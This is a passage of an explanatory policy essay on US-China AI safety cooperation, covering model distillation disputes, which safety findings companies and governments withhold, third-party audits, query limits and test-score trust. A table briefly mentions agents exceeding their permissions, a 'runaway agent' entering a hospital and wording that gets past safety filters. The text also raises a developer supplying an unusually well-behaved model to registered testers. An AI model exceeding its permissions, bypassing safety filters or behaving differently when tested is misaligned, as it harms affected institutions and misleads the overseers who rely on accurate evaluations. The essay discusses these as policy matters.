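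In its reply to the advisory, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of tying "the interests of individual companies and capital to national security". The accusation is partly fair, since three security agencies had intervened in what began as a breach of customer terms. But a copied model can acquire the original's hacking ability, so the dispute isn't purely commercial.

American officials have their own experience to draw on, including the accusations in the Cox report. Toner mentions Linwei Ding, a Chinese national convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential AI information from Google while he worked there. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes research on distilling models that is linked to China's army. An American security officer who gets a request for model access from a Chinese safety laboratory will probably think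 of such cases before safety. An analyst told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that these beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

Neither government can easily prove its good faith, because a careful country and a hostile one could make the same proposals. China would ask for access to American models whether it was hostile or worried about the models' safety. The United States would propose tests for Chinese open-weight models whether it feared that terrorists would use them or only wanted to slow China down.

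### Company secrets and state secrets

Companies and governments keep secrets for different reasons, and they would hold back different safety findings. A company wants to protect its training methods from competitors and its customers' names and data from everyone. Its lawyers also worry that a written record of a known danger will help someone sue. If the company is publicly traded, a bad result can cost investors money, and the company generally can't privately tell a foreign partner anything that would move its share price. A company preparing a share offering has the same worry when it most needs good news. MiniMax and Z.ai are publicly traded, and their shares fell by more than 6% on the day after the chip rule.

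A government mainly wants to withhold knowledge of weapons and of vulnerabilities in computer systems, whether its own systems or those its spies might exploit.

| Safety finding | Why a company would hold it back | Why a government would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| How often an agent exceeds its permissions | Customers, investors and plaintiffs may use it | Usually no reason |
| The training change that fixed the problem | Competitors can copy it | Only if it also makes models much more capable |
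| Wording that gets past a safety filter | It is embarrassing, and users can exploit it until the company fixes it | It may unlock help with weapons or hacking |
| A flaw that an agent found in common software | The software may belong to a customer | Attackers could use it, and so could the government's own spies |
| Questions about making a biological weapon | Little reason | The questions and answers teach the reader |
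| Which hospital a runaway agent entered | The hospital may sue or leave | The hospital's defences may still be weak |

Most of the findings that would reassure a rival are company secrets rather than state secrets. That makes them somewhat easier to share, because a law can require companies to publish. A delay of a few months also removes much of the commercial harm, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon stays dangerous much longer.

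Toner also thinks companies could disclose a lot without losing their advantage. She lists test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for considering a model safe enough, and how far AI has automated their own research. A competitor could not learn how to build the model from any of this. But she was advising Congress on what Americans should know, and she would give results on hacking and weapons to the US government, not the public. Even if American companies could safely share figures on automated research with each other, Beijing might use them to work out how far behind it is. The goals and the reasons for considering a model safe look easiest to share with China.

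### What could limit the leaks

The safest way to let outsiders test a closed model is to have a trusted third party do it. Toner suggests auditors who work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. If they take away only scores, nobody can train a model on the answers. Finding auditors whom both countries trust is difficult. Singapore is an obvious candidate, but the November rule lists it among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" of chips, so a testing centre there might need American licences for its own computers. Auditors can also take what they learn to their next job.

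Researchers could instead share their testing methods without sharing the models. This is the easiest remedy to start with because no model's answers would cross the border. But each side would have to believe the other's reported scores for closed models, and the methods can help a developer more than intended. Software that sets tasks and scores them automatically is also what a developer needs to train an agent by trial and error. Training an agent on a test of whether it respects limits may do some good, but training it on a hacking test would make it better at hacking.

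Query limits intended to prevent distillation would probably hurt testers more than copiers. The campaign that Anthropic reported involved 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, so it averaged fewer than 700 per account. A limit of 1,000 per account would hardly have slowed it, but would have stopped an honest tester from finishing one serious experiment. Stricter identity checks are also weak. Lawfare reports that resellers sometimes recruit real people in poor countries to pass them in person, and that the resellers' customers include professors, students and hobbyists as well as companies that want to copy models.

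The agencies also recommend that developers secretly give suspected copiers slightly worse answers. This defence would give foreign testers another reason to doubt their results. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers about such changes, but a developer can do this only if it knows who they are. A Chinese laboratory that tests an American model without registering could measure the weakened version and publish the wrong score. If it registers, the developer knows about the test and could supply an unusually well-behaved model.

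Finally, the two governments could keep trade disputes out of their safety talks. The Center for American Progress urged both sides not to spend the September session on distillation and export controls. This is sensible advice for an agenda, but it is hard to follow when the same officials handle both subjects. A complete separation would also leave out the safety question of whether copied models keep the safeguards of the originals.

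The Chinese government has itself kept the dispute somewhat separate from talks on AI. Its Commerce Ministry offered constructive talks on AI in the same statement that rejected the advisory and threatened countermeasures. The chip rule was harder to keep separate. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* warned that the disagreement over chips might affect the dialogue on AI safety that officials were expected to hold.
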